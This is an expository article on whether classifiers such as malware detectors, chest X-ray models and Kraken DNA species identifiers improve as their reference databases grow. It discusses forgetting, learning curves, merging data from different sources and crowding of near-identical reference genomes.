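# Whether a detection model keeps improving as its reference database grows

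## How a classifier takes in new labelled examples

A detection model, or detector, is a classifier that flags one kind of thing, such as malicious programs, tumours on scans, or AI-made images. Developers build it from examples whose correct answers they know, and they keep adding to this collection, called the reference database, after the detector enters use. A larger database often improves the detector, sometimes a great deal, but the outcome depends on how the model incorporates the new entries, what those entries are, and which cases the developers test it on. A single update can raise accuracy on one set of cases and lower it on another.

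### A small malware detector

Suppose a company runs a detector that classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless, and collects a new batch of files every month. A file's label is the class that an analyst, or a vote among antivirus products, has assigned to it. Software first converts each file into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a feature vector. EMBER, a public collection of Windows files used in much of this research, has 2,381 numbers per file, including header data and imported functions.

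The detector computes a score f(x) between 0 and 1 from the feature vector x. This score estimates the probability that the file is malicious, and the detector flags the file if the score exceeds a decision threshold chosen by the company. A neural network computes the score using adjustable numbers called weights. Training means repeatedly running labelled examples through the network, measuring how far the scores are from the labels, and changing the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It can start from random weights or from a pretrained model, which is a network already trained on another, usually much larger, collection.

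In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) used the EMBER dataset to measure how much malware a classifier misses when it ignores new batches. They trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the first month of files and tested it on each later month, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files. It caught 56.6% of the malware on average when they never updated it, and 86.7% when they retrained it every month on all the labelled files so far. The retrained version had newer examples as well as more of them, and malware changes over time (a process called drift), so the comparison cannot show how much of this large gain came from the database's growth.

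### Three ways in

Storing a new example is the least disruptive way to use it. A matching classifier labels an input by finding the stored entries most like it, so a new entry takes effect at once. *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage* (Nakata, Ng and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement. A pretrained network, the encoder, turns each labelled image into a vector, which the system stores with its label. The system encodes a new image the same way and labels it by a vote among the ten or so nearest stored vectors. Adding an entry takes one pass through the encoder and changes no weights. Storing 1.28 million entries took 5.3 GB, and searching them added 3.6% to the processing time per image. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the operator can delete it.

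*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) describes the same kind of system for malware. It compares the individual functions of a suspect program with a database of known code and adds confirmed detections to that database. The old entries stay in place, but a new one can change the answer for an old case if it is closer to that case than its former neighbours. The encoder learns nothing from these additions, which limits the system. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues, 2026) tested an encoder on 17 malware families (groups of related programs) that were not in its training data. Without retraining, the nearest stored entry belonged to the right family 73.1% of the time, about twelve times better than chance, but an analyst relying on it would still get a wrong answer in more than a quarter of cases.

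At the other extreme is full retraining, in which the company adds the batch to its database, discards the current model and trains a new one from the starting point on all the examples it has chosen for the new version. Old examples then count as much as new ones, if the company has kept them. Minnei and colleagues note that a long-running system may use a sliding window, dropping the oldest files so that they don't outnumber the recent ones.

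Retraining on all past examples is difficult because there are so many of them. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 450,000 new malware samples a day. The work adds up even for EMBER's 2018 files, which the paper divides into twelve monthly batches totalling about 751,000. A company that retrained on all the files collected so far at the end of each month would train on about 4.3 million examples over the year, counting one pass per version, compared with 751,000 if it used only the newest batch each time.

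The cheaper option is an incremental update, in which the company keeps the current model and trains it further, mainly or only on the new batch. Each step adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, without a mechanism to preserve the fit to earlier ones. Later training can therefore overwrite what the model learned from old data, which is called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. On the monthly EMBER batches, Rahman and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 93.1% when they updated the model on new data only and 96.4% when they trained on all data so far.

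Papers in this field use these two policies as reference points under various names. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware, calls them "None" or "Naive" and "Joint", and adds a compromise, replay, which mixes some stored old examples into the training on new ones. In practice the routes combine in other ways too:

- A warm start begins a new round of training from the previous model's weights, whatever data the round then uses. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) reports that its neural detectors did better with a warm start than from scratch, in a setting where analysts labelled only 50 new apps a month.
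- *FARM* (2026) first adds a new malware family as a stored prototype, the average vector of a few examples, so that the system can recognise the family straight away. Full retraining follows once enough samples have accumulated.

All three routes need labels, which often take an expert's time. Minnei and colleagues found that labelling a well-chosen 10% of each EMBER batch gave a detection rate of up to 85.5%, compared with 86.7% for labelling everything.

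### Three meanings of "improve"

A company that says an update has improved its detector could mean any of three things. The new version may score higher on a fixed test set that the company put aside long ago, do better on this month's files, or recognise more classes, such as malware families that the old version had no label for.

An accuracy table keeps the first two apart. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced it for models that learn a sequence of tasks, and months can stand in for tasks. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy of the model on the test data of period j after it has trained on period i. With invented numbers for a detector that receives incremental updates:

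| Model version | January test files | February test files | March test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| After January training | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| After February training | 91% | 95% | 87% |
| After March training | 84% | 90% | 94% |

The March column shows the detector improving with every update, from 80% to 94%, while the January column shows it getting worse each time, from 95% to 84%. How much that decline matters depends on whether January's malware is still in circulation, and attackers have a reason to keep it there. Rahman and colleagues describe a "retrograde" attack, in which someone reintroduces old malware that an updated detector no longer recognises.

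Lopez-Paz and Ranzato summarize the table in a few figures. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 89.3%. Backward transfer is the average difference between the last row and the diagonal, which shows each version's accuracy on the month it has just trained on. Here the differences are (84 − 95) and (90 − 95), which average to −8 points. Researchers call a large negative value forgetting. The cells above the diagonal show each version's accuracy on months it has not yet seen.

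Average scores can understate how much a detector forgets. After every update, Rahman and colleagues average the detector's scores over the months seen so far, and then they average those averages. Calculated this way, the invented detector scores 92.4%, three points above its final version, because the early versions had little to forget. Their 93.1% for new-data-only updates is calculated the same way.

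*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping old training examples improved a classifier's average score on past and current data, but not on current and future data. The study updated a neural network on three-month batches of Android apps, using either the new batch alone or all batches so far. It measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On past and current test data, training on all batches scored 87.8, compared with 84.5 for the new batch alone. On current and future data, both methods scored 82.7.

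The third meaning is the most demanding. In *FreeMOCA*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell EMBER's malware families apart, starting with 50 families and adding another 50 in ten steps. Updating the network on only the new families gave an average accuracy of 22.9%, compared with 88.5% for training on all the data. In Rahman and colleagues' two-class task on EMBER, updating on only the new data had lowered accuracy by about three points. The two studies used different networks, but the contents of the batches are the likelier reason for the gap. In the two-class task, each month's batch contains both harmless and malicious files, and many families recur, so the network sees examples similar to earlier ones. A batch made up of new families contains no examples of the earlier families.

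### Error rates and the threshold

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, counts a missed virus and a false alarm as the same kind of mistake. Three other measures separate them.

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious.

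Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, since the detector then flags more malicious and benign samples. An update also shifts the detector's scores, so the old threshold may produce a different false positive rate in the new version. The new version can then seem better at detecting malware only because it flags more samples. Minnei and colleagues avoid this by comparing all versions at the same 1% false positive rate.

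One error rate alone can mislead, because it can fall while the other rises sharply. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and left them unchanged. One detector missed 1.7% of malware among apps from the same period and 64% among apps from 2018 to 2025, while its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

Precision depends on something outside the detector altogether, namely how common malware is among the files it examines. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious and the company scans 100,000 files. Of the 100 malicious ones, a detector with a 99% true positive rate catches 99. Of the 99,900 harmless ones, a 1% false positive rate flags 999. The analysts receive 1,098 alarms, and only 99 of them, or 9%, are real. In general, with p for the share of malicious files,

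precision = (true positive rate × p) / (true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)).

The accuracy of this detector is 99%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists neglecting this arithmetic, known as the base rate fallacy, among ten common pitfalls of the field. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. The field still has no agreed standard for an acceptable false positive rate. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), most work that takes the problem seriously reaches a rate between 1% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, about half the alarms in the example above would be real.

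The detector that Minnei and colleagues retrained monthly has 86.7% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Malicious and harmless files are about equally common in EMBER, and at that ratio its precision would be about 99%. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, its precision would be 8%, compared with 5% for the detector that they never updated. Retraining finds 30 more of every 100 malicious files, but at that rate it hardly changes the alarms an analyst sees, because nearly all of them come from harmless files and both versions wrongly flag 1% of those.

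## When more examples raise or lower accuracy on unchanging data

Monthly retraining gave Minnei and colleagues' detector both more files and newer ones. To isolate the effect of growth, suppose malware stops changing, every new batch has the same mix of files as the old ones, and the company fully retrains the detector each time. More examples then usually raise accuracy, but by less and less as the database grows. The exceptions that matter most in practice occur when the new examples come from a different source.

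### The usual curve

A learning curve plots a model's error on new cases against the number of examples in its training set. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over many random training sets of each size, because any single set may be unrepresentative. To estimate it, a developer sets aside test data, trains on larger and larger parts of the rest, and repeats this with different random splits. The results often lie close to the formula

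error(n) = c + a·n^(−b).

Here n is the number of training examples and c is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The other term, a·n^(−b), is the reducible error, which follows a power law. The constant a sets its overall size, and the exponent b sets how fast it falls as n grows.

Multiplying the data by k multiplies the reducible error by k^(−b), so halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples. That is 4 times the data if b = 0.5 and 16 times if b = 0.25. No amount of data removes c. The following invented detector has a floor of 2% and a total error of 10% at 10,000 examples:

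| Training examples | Error if b = 0.5 | Error if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 40,000 | 6% | 7.7% |
| 160,000 | 4% | 6% |
| 640,000 | 3% | 4.8% |
| 2,560,000 | 2.5% | 4% |

The percentage drop in reducible error depends on how much the database grows relative to its current size. With b = 0.5, a company that collects an equal batch each month doubles its database in the second month and cuts the reducible error by 29%, while the thirteenth batch enlarges the database by only a twelfth and cuts the reducible error by about 4%.

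*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes this shape to the uneven frequency of the things a model has to learn. Suppose a detector recognises a malware family once it has seen one example. If there are K equally common families, the share it has not yet seen after n examples is about e^(−n/K), which falls much faster than a power law. In practice, a few families are usually common and many are rare, so most later examples repeat families the detector already recognises. If the k-th most common family has a frequency proportional to 1/k², then n examples will typically cover the families with frequencies above 1/n, which are roughly the √n most common. The remaining families make up roughly 1/√n of all malware, so b = 0.5.

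### Measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) fitted this formula to 1,648 curves. A graduate cohort of 127 people ran the same procedure on 18 public datasets of 303 to 53,940 rows, with tasks such as predicting credit defaults. For classifiers, the error was 1 minus the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it doesn't depend on a decision threshold.

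The formula fitted well (it explained more than 80% of the variation in error) for 77.7% of the curves. The median exponent was 0.495 overall, 0.83 for linear and logistic regression, 0.48 for boosted trees and 0.325 for random forests. For these three kinds of model, halving the reducible error takes about 2.3, 4.2 and 8.4 times the data, respectively. A model with a steeper curve isn't necessarily more accurate. The linear models had more error to reduce, and boosted trees had the lowest error on half of the datasets when trained on all the data.

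Those datasets are small compared with the databases behind many detectors. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) reports results for training sets of 10,000 to about ten million examples on eight real-world tasks, including bank fraud detection. On many of the tasks, boosted trees and neural networks were still improving at the largest sizes, but performance on a market-forecasting task levelled off at around one million examples. Most of the test sets came from a later period than the training data, so these results include some drift.

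For neural networks, the pattern goes back to Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), who measured it in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Their image classifiers did little better than guessing with fewer than about 25 images for each of 1,000 classes. Beyond that point, the error fell with an exponent of 0.309 when only the network's first answer counted and 0.488 when the right class only had to be among its top five, so the rate of improvement depends on what counts as an error. Across the four fields, the exponents usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.07, halving the error takes about 20,000 times the data. Better network designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as the data grew.

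### What sets the floor

Part of the error floor comes from overlap between the classes. If 90% of the files with a particular feature vector are malicious and 10% are harmless, the best possible detector flags them all and is wrong about the harmless 10%. The overlap often exists only because the features leave something out. Two programs with the same header data and imported functions may behave differently when they run, and a detector that uses only those features can't tell them apart. In *Data-IQ* (2022), the share of ambiguous cases rose as a dataset grew, because a larger sample contained more cases with matching features and different outcomes. More cases can't lower this part of the floor, though recording another feature can.

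Wrong labels also lower measured accuracy. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 98%. In the training data, scattered errors mostly slow learning, since the correct labels outnumber them. Consistent errors are worse, because more data with the same errors reinforces them.

The floor also depends on the model's size. In tests by Hestness and colleagues, a speech recogniser with 1.7 million weights stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million weights stopped after about 860 hours. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found a similar limit for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. With a million labels, probes had an error of 18% on a language model with 0.5 billion weights and 5.6% on one with 72 billion. A larger model may therefore help when a detector stops improving.

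Developers would like to know the floor before they pay for more labels. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fits a curve of this type to chest X-ray classifiers trained on very few positive examples (such as 5, 10, 15 and 20) and uses it to estimate how many labels are needed for an AUROC of 90%. The floor is hard to estimate because a slow decline towards a low floor looks much like a fast decline towards a high one. In Ding's fits, boosted trees had a median floor of 0.208 and random forests 0.110, although boosted trees won more often at full data. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that a fitted floor is not a measurement of the true one. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), repeated estimates of the floor varied wildly, and the paper considers them unreliable until the curve begins to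 level off. A fitted curve predicts the effect of doubling the database reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a hundredfold increase.

The formula also assumes that the n examples are independent. A detector learns little more from a thousand slightly altered copies of one malicious file than from the first copy, and the extra copies mainly give that file more weight in training. A company can therefore double its database and get little of the improvement the formula predicts.

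Varied training examples can make up for having far fewer of them. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) trained a deepfake detector on real images from 50 domains, plus artificial fakes made from those same images. Its average AUROC on other datasets levelled off at around 5,000 real images. With 25,000 it reached 91.3%, ahead of earlier detectors trained on a standard set of face forgeries. This fits the result of Minnei and colleagues, whose detector did almost as well with a well-chosen tenth of the labels as with all of them.

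### Curves that get worse

Error can rise as n grows, although the formula rules this out and, according to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022), most researchers expect more data to help. Viering and Loog reviewed many counterexamples and concluded that no single formula describes all learning curves. To measure how common these exceptions are, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, ran about two dozen standard training algorithms, with default settings, on 72 curated classification datasets. In 11% of the curves, error rose significantly at some point as the data grew. In another few per cent, gains sped up at some point instead of shrinking, so 14% of curves were ill-behaved in total.

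The rate depended heavily on the algorithm. It was 1.9% for gradient boosting, 3.0% for random forests and 3.8% for nearest-neighbour matching, all within the 5% that the statistical test could produce by chance. It was 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range largely fixed the neural network's curves but did little for most of the other algorithms.

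In about 7% of the curves, the error rose and did not recover within the sizes tested, a pattern called dipping. It can happen when the form of the model doesn't suit the data. For example, a nearest-centroid classifier assigns each input to the class whose average is closest. More data makes those averages more accurate, but the boundary halfway between them may still separate the classes poorly, and the rougher averages from a small sample can give a better boundary.

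Other error curves rise to a peak and then fall as the number of examples grows, a pattern researchers call sample-wise double descent. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) demonstrates it in a linear model with d adjustable weights.

- With far fewer than d examples, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and training tends to find one with small weights, whose predictions are fairly stable.
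- With about d examples, only one setting fits. It has to reproduce every error in the data, often by means of very large weights, and its predictions on new cases are at their worst.
- With far more than d examples, no setting fits them all, and the errors in individual examples average out.

Adding examples when n is a little below d therefore raises the error. EMBER describes each file with 2,381 numbers, so a plain linear detector would do worst when trained on about 2,400 files, far fewer than the roughly 60,000 in a monthly batch.

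For a neural network, the location of the peak depends on training as well as the number of weights. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It grows with the size of the network and the length of training, and test error tends to peak when the training set is about that large. As a database grows, a fixed network's test error can therefore rise and later fall again. In one translation task, some networks did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. Quadrupling the data did not improve mid-sized image classifiers trained with some wrong labels. Wrong labels make the peak higher because a network that can only just fit its data has to distort its other predictions to fit them.

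The usual fix is early stopping. During training, the developer regularly checks the error on separate validation examples and stops when it no longer falls, before the network has fitted every label. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data worsen results when they stopped at the best point, though they knew of no reason why it couldn't. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in large scaling studies of language models and vision networks. For a company that retrains with early stopping on a large database, this peak is a minor risk.

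### Merging data from different sources

The risk is larger when a developer expands a database by adding a collection from another hospital, vendor or country, as often happens. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public chest X-ray datasets, each representing a hospital, and nine labels, such as pneumonia. They trained one version of each network on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both versions on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the four accuracies for diseased and healthy patients at the two hospitals.

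Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the researchers held the size of the training set constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit of merging came from having more images.

They attribute this to a false cue, or spurious correlation. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset, MIMIC, and 1.3% in another, NIH. In the merged data, knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict pneumonia, although it does not help tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. The cue is also easy to pick up, since a network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

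A network that relies on this cue gets better at recognising sick MIMIC patients and healthy NIH patients, and worse at recognising healthy MIMIC patients and sick NIH patients. Accuracy moved this way in 37 of the 47 harmed cases, which is good evidence for the explanation. The decision threshold may still account for some of the loss. Adding a hospital with little disease tends to lower a network's scores, so at an unchanged threshold the network misses more sick patients even if it ranks patients as well as before. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, which suggests that many of the networks rarely predicted it. Compton and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which training on two hospitals improved average accuracy and AUROC, so whether combining hospitals' data appears to help can depend on the measure used.

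Data from a new source can also make a model worse simply because it differs from the cases the model has to predict. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 hospitals. For one hospital, a logistic regression trained on that hospital's own patients had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding patients from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding patients from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

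In the simplest version of their model, the original source supplies n₁ of the n training examples, and the distance between the training data and the target hospital is

(n₁/n)·δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n)·δ₂,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the distances of the original and the added data from the target. If δ₂ is larger, every added example moves the training data further from the target, while the larger n reduces random error. Either effect can win. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with the three least similar hospitals added.

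*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) added about 14 million samples to the 2.3 million deepfake samples in its training data, and the model's AUROC on deepfakes fell by 4.9%. The paper's explanation is that the proportions and quality of the data, and how well the sources complement one another, matter more than the total amount.

### Balancing and selecting data

Developers can often recover the gain by changing what they add. To remove the false cue, Compton and colleagues discarded healthy images from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same share of sick patients. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where merging had hurt it. Training on both hospitals then beat training on one in 33 of those 45 cases, but leaving out the second hospital would still have been better in the other 12. Balancing also discards data, and it made the result worse in 26 of the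 61 cases where merging had already helped.

Shen and colleagues instead choose sources before merging them. They train a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's patients from the target hospital's, and use its confidence as a score of how different the two hospitals are. This score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in performance when a model trained on one hospital's data was applied to another's. That correlation is weak, but comparisons of the patients' age, sex, race and death rates showed no significant correlation. A developer can use the score to narrow down the candidates, then train with and without each remaining one and compare the results on the target hospital's cases.

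That comparison should cover subgroups as well as the average. At the hospital where the three most similar sources raised the AUROC to 0.855, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients fell from 75% to 50%, although the samples were small.

The choice of validation data also matters, because developers use it to tune a model and decide when to stop training. On several tasks that Rubachev and colleagues studied, neural networks tuned on validation data resembling the training set got worse on later test cases once the training set passed about a million examples, even though they kept improving on cases similar to the training set. When the validation examples were closer to those test cases, performance generally held steady or improved as the training set grew.

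## Detectors that match against stored entries

Adding entries to a matching classifier's database can make it misclassify inputs it used to get right, in two ways. When a new entry is closely related to a stored one, it is harder to tell which of them an input belongs to, and each added entry is one more that an input could match by chance. Researchers have measured the first effect mostly in DNA classification and the second mostly in face recognition.

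### How DNA matching works

To find out which microbes are in a sample of soil, seawater or stool, a laboratory sequences all the DNA in it at once. The machine produces millions of short fragments, called reads, which are often about 100 letters long. The reads aren't labeled by organism. Kraken, a widely used program, identifies them by comparing them with a database of known genomes. That database usually comes from RefSeq, a public collection run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information.

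Kraken works in three steps:

1. It cuts every stored genome into overlapping strings of k letters, called k-mers. With k = 31, a stretch of 101 letters contains 71 of them.
2. It gives each k-mer a label. If only one species has the k-mer, the label is that species. If several species share it, the label is their lowest common ancestor, the smallest group in the tree of life that contains them all. For two species of the same genus, that is the genus.
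3. It looks up the k-mers of a new read. A species scores one point for each k-mer that has its own label or the label of a group it belongs to. Kraken follows the highest-scoring branch of the tree and reports the most specific label that the read matched on it.

Suppose the database contains only one species of a genus, species A. All 71 k-mers of a 101-letter read from A have the label A, and Kraken reports species A. The curators then add species B from the same genus, and its genome contains the same 101 letters. All 71 labels change to the genus, so Kraken can report only the genus. A's genome is still in the database, and deleting B would restore the old answer.

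A single difference between the relatives can prevent this. If B has another letter in the middle of the stretch, the 31 k-mers that include that letter still belong to A alone, and the other 40 are reassigned to the genus. Species A scores 71 and B scores 40, so Kraken still reports A. A read loses its species label only when other species together contain all of its k-mers. Each added relative makes that more likely, even if every entry is correctly labelled and free of contamination. If two genomes are 98% identical and their differences are scattered at random, about 53% of the 31-mers in one also occur in the other.

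A correct answer that gives only the genus may not be useful. *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax, belongs to the same genus as many harmless soil bacteria, so a laboratory looking for anthrax needs to know the species.

### RefSeq's growth from 2003 to 2024

Nasko, Koren and colleagues (2018), in *RefSeq database growth influences the accuracy of k-mer-based … species identification*, were the first to measure this effect across RefSeq's history. They rebuilt nine past releases of its bacterial genomes and ran Kraken with each one on the same 10,000 simulated reads, 1,000 from each of ten known bacteria. Four of the nine releases show the pattern:

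| RefSeq release | Correct genus | Correct species | Wrong species | Genus or higher only | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2003) | 38% | 29% | 8% | 1% | 62% |
| 30 (2008) | 74% | 60% | 7% | 8% | 25% |
| 60 (2013) | 96% | 57% | 9% | 31% | 3% |
| 80 (2017) | 94% | 28% | 8% | 61% | 3% |

The first column of results includes reads for which Kraken named a species in the right genus. Until 2008, new genomes mostly filled gaps, and Kraken got better at identifying both genus and species. After that, correct genus answers kept rising for a while, but correct species answers fell by more than half. Wrong species answers stayed between 7% and 9% throughout, so Kraken gave less specific answers without making more mistakes. A laboratory that needed only the genus would have been right to install every release up to 60, while one that needed the species would have done best to stop at release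 30.

The contents of RefSeq explain the timing. Its number of bacterial species doubled about every three years, but by 2018 its number of genera had not doubled for almost six years. The first release had fewer than two species per genus, and release 89 had nearly eight.

The test used only ten bacteria, but real samples that RefSeq covered well gave similar results. In samples from a human mouth and a human gut, the share of reads identified to species also rose and then fell. In a sample of ocean water, where most organisms were still missing from the database, the share rose slightly with each release.

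In *More Data is Not Always Better*, Lazzaro, Rossignolo and Comin (2026) repeated the experiment with Kraken 2, a newer version that saves memory by storing only a selection of k-mers. They tested 12 releases of its standard database, which grew from 16,674 species in September 2020 to 27,634 in December 2024. On a human gut sample, the F1 score for identifying each read's species fell from 0.66 to 0.47.

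By their counts, the classifier assigned about 1.08 million fewer gut reads to the right species with the newest release than with the oldest. Wrong species assignments increased by 153,000 and unassigned reads by 49,000. The remaining 880,000 or so, about four fifths of the loss, were assigned only at the genus level or above, as the lowest-common-ancestor rule predicts.

The size of the drop is less certain, because nobody knows which organisms the gut reads came from. Lazzaro and colleagues made the "true" labels themselves by comparing each read with all the reference genomes using BLAST, a slower and more thorough search program. They kept only the reads that matched exactly one genome, with at least 95% identity. The labels therefore also come from searching a reference database, and the paper does not state which release they used.

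If the labels came from an old release, a read from a species that RefSeq added later could have been given the name of a relative already in the database. A newer database that named the right species would then count as wrong. The 95% requirement doesn't rule this out, since Nasko and colleagues describe a *Bacillus cereus* genome that is 98.5% identical to *Bacillus anthracis*. Keeping only the reads that match one genome also favours the releases most similar to the one behind the labels, because those reads were selected for being unambiguous in that release.

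The same problem affects Lazzaro and colleagues' marine sample, where the F-score fell from 0.67 to 0.59. They labelled it with BLAST too, although it comes from CAMI2, a public benchmark that includes the correct labels. *Precise and scalable metagenomic profiling with sample-tailored minimizer libraries* (Nyström-Persson, Bapatdhar and Ghosh, 2025) describes the benchmark's marine samples as simulated and uses those labels. The most trustworthy of the three results comes from a sample that Lazzaro and colleagues simulated from 50 known species. Its F-score fell from 0.88 to 0.83, so the harm is real but may be much smaller than the gut sample suggests.

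They also found that genus-level scores fell as the database grew, whereas Nasko and colleagues had seen a large rise. The two results are compatible because the earlier rise came from filling gaps in the database and had ended by release 60, when nearly every read had a match. Once few gaps remain, further growth mainly adds k-mers that several genera share.

### What a larger database gains

Whether growth helps overall depends on how many of the organisms in a sample are still missing from the database. Zhao, Cristian and Rosen (2020), in *Keeping up with the genomes*, measured both effects with NBC++, a program that stores how often each k-mer occurs in each species' genomes. From these frequencies it estimates how probable a read would be if it came from each species, and it always reports the species with the highest estimate. A new genome changes only the counts for its own species,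 so the operator can add it without rebuilding the database. Adding the genomes of 2018 took about 5 hours, compared with more than 16 for a rebuild.

A version of NBC++ was trained on the genomes available in each year from 1999 to 2019, and each version was tested on reads simulated from genomes in the 2019 collection that had been kept out of training. Accuracy on species already in the database fell to a little over 80% by 2005, as similar species were added, and then levelled off. Accuracy on all reads kept rising and passed 60% by 2018. This overall accuracy is roughly the accuracy on species in the database multiplied by the share of reads that came from those species, so it rose as that share grew. The share was still below 80% in 2019.

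NBC++ always names a species, so crowding leads it to give wrong answers where Kraken would give vague ones. Reads are also more likely to be misassigned to species with many stored genomes, because a larger collection is more likely to contain any given rare k-mer. In one part of the test, NBC++ assigned 7,285 reads to the wrong phylum, a group far broader than a genus. More than a third of them went to *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism, which had 242 genomes in the database. One frequent source of these reads was *Buchnera aphidicola*, a harmless bacterium found in aphids, which had 62 genomes. In a pathogen detector, such errors would be false alarms about a dangerous organism, and adding more *C. botulinum* genomes could make them more common.

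*The Naïve Bayes classifier++ for metagenomic taxonomic classification* (Duan, Hearne and colleagues, 2024) compares databases of 4,634, 18,237 and 319,554 genomes. Both NBC++ and Kraken 2 did better with the deeper databases when every class counted equally in the average, so that common groups could not hide failures on rare ones. This is weaker evidence than a yearly comparison on fixed reads, because the study tested each database on reads from its own held-out genomes, so the test cases changed with the database. Both programs still had difficulty identifying species when the database covered bacteria, viruses and more complex life together.

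The clearest measure of how much the right entries help comes from research on cattle. In *Investigating the impact of database choice*, Smith, Glendinning and colleagues (2022) simulated reads from 460 microbes that live in the rumen, a cow's first stomach, and classified the reads with Kraken 2.

| Database | Correct species | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| RefSeq | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| RefSeq plus the 460 rumen genomes | 88.9% | 0.35% |
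| The 460 rumen genomes alone | 92.6% | 0.13% |

Adding the 460 genomes to RefSeq raised correct species answers by 66 percentage points. Crowding from the other entries in RefSeq lowered them by less than four points. This is a best case, because the test reads came from the same genomes that the researchers added. An entry helps name a species only if it has a usable name itself. When the researchers instead added 4,941 draft genomes assembled from rumen samples, most without a formal species name, correct species answers rose only to 25.9%.

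### Recovering the species

Deleting entries at random is a poor way to reduce crowding. Kraken 2 offers smaller versions of its databases that keep nearly all the species but discard many k-mers to save memory. In tests by Lazzaro and colleagues, switching from the 84 GB standard database to the 8 GB version lowered Kraken 2's F-score from 0.47 to 0.35 on the gut sample and from 0.59 to 0.20 on the marine sample.

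Bracken corrects Kraken's totals without changing the database. It calculates how much of each genome is identical to other genomes in the database, then uses those proportions to divide among the species the reads that Kraken could assign only to their genus. Suppose that only 20% of the reads from species A, and 20% of those from species B, contain a k-mer that identifies the species. Kraken assigns 150 reads to A, 50 to B and 800 to their genus. The 150 reads imply a total of 750 from A, and the 50 imply 250 from B, so Bracken assigns 600 of the 800 to A and 200 to B. This estimates how common each species is, but doesn't identify which species each of the 800 reads came from.

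Nasko and colleagues found that with release 70, Bracken distributed 95% of the reads among species, whereas Kraken had named a species for 51%. But on average across the releases, Bracken assigned 15% of the reads to species outside the ten in the sample. It did worst with organisms that were missing from the database but had close relatives in it. One was a *Bacillus cereus* strain from the International Space Station, absent from every release they tested. Bracken assigned its reads to the right species only 29% of the time on average, and often chose *Bacillus anthracis* instead. Kraken's answer was safer here because it identified only the genus, *Bacillus*, which was correct. Bracken also has to search the whole database against itself before it can start, and for release 80 this would have taken too much computing for the researchers to attempt.

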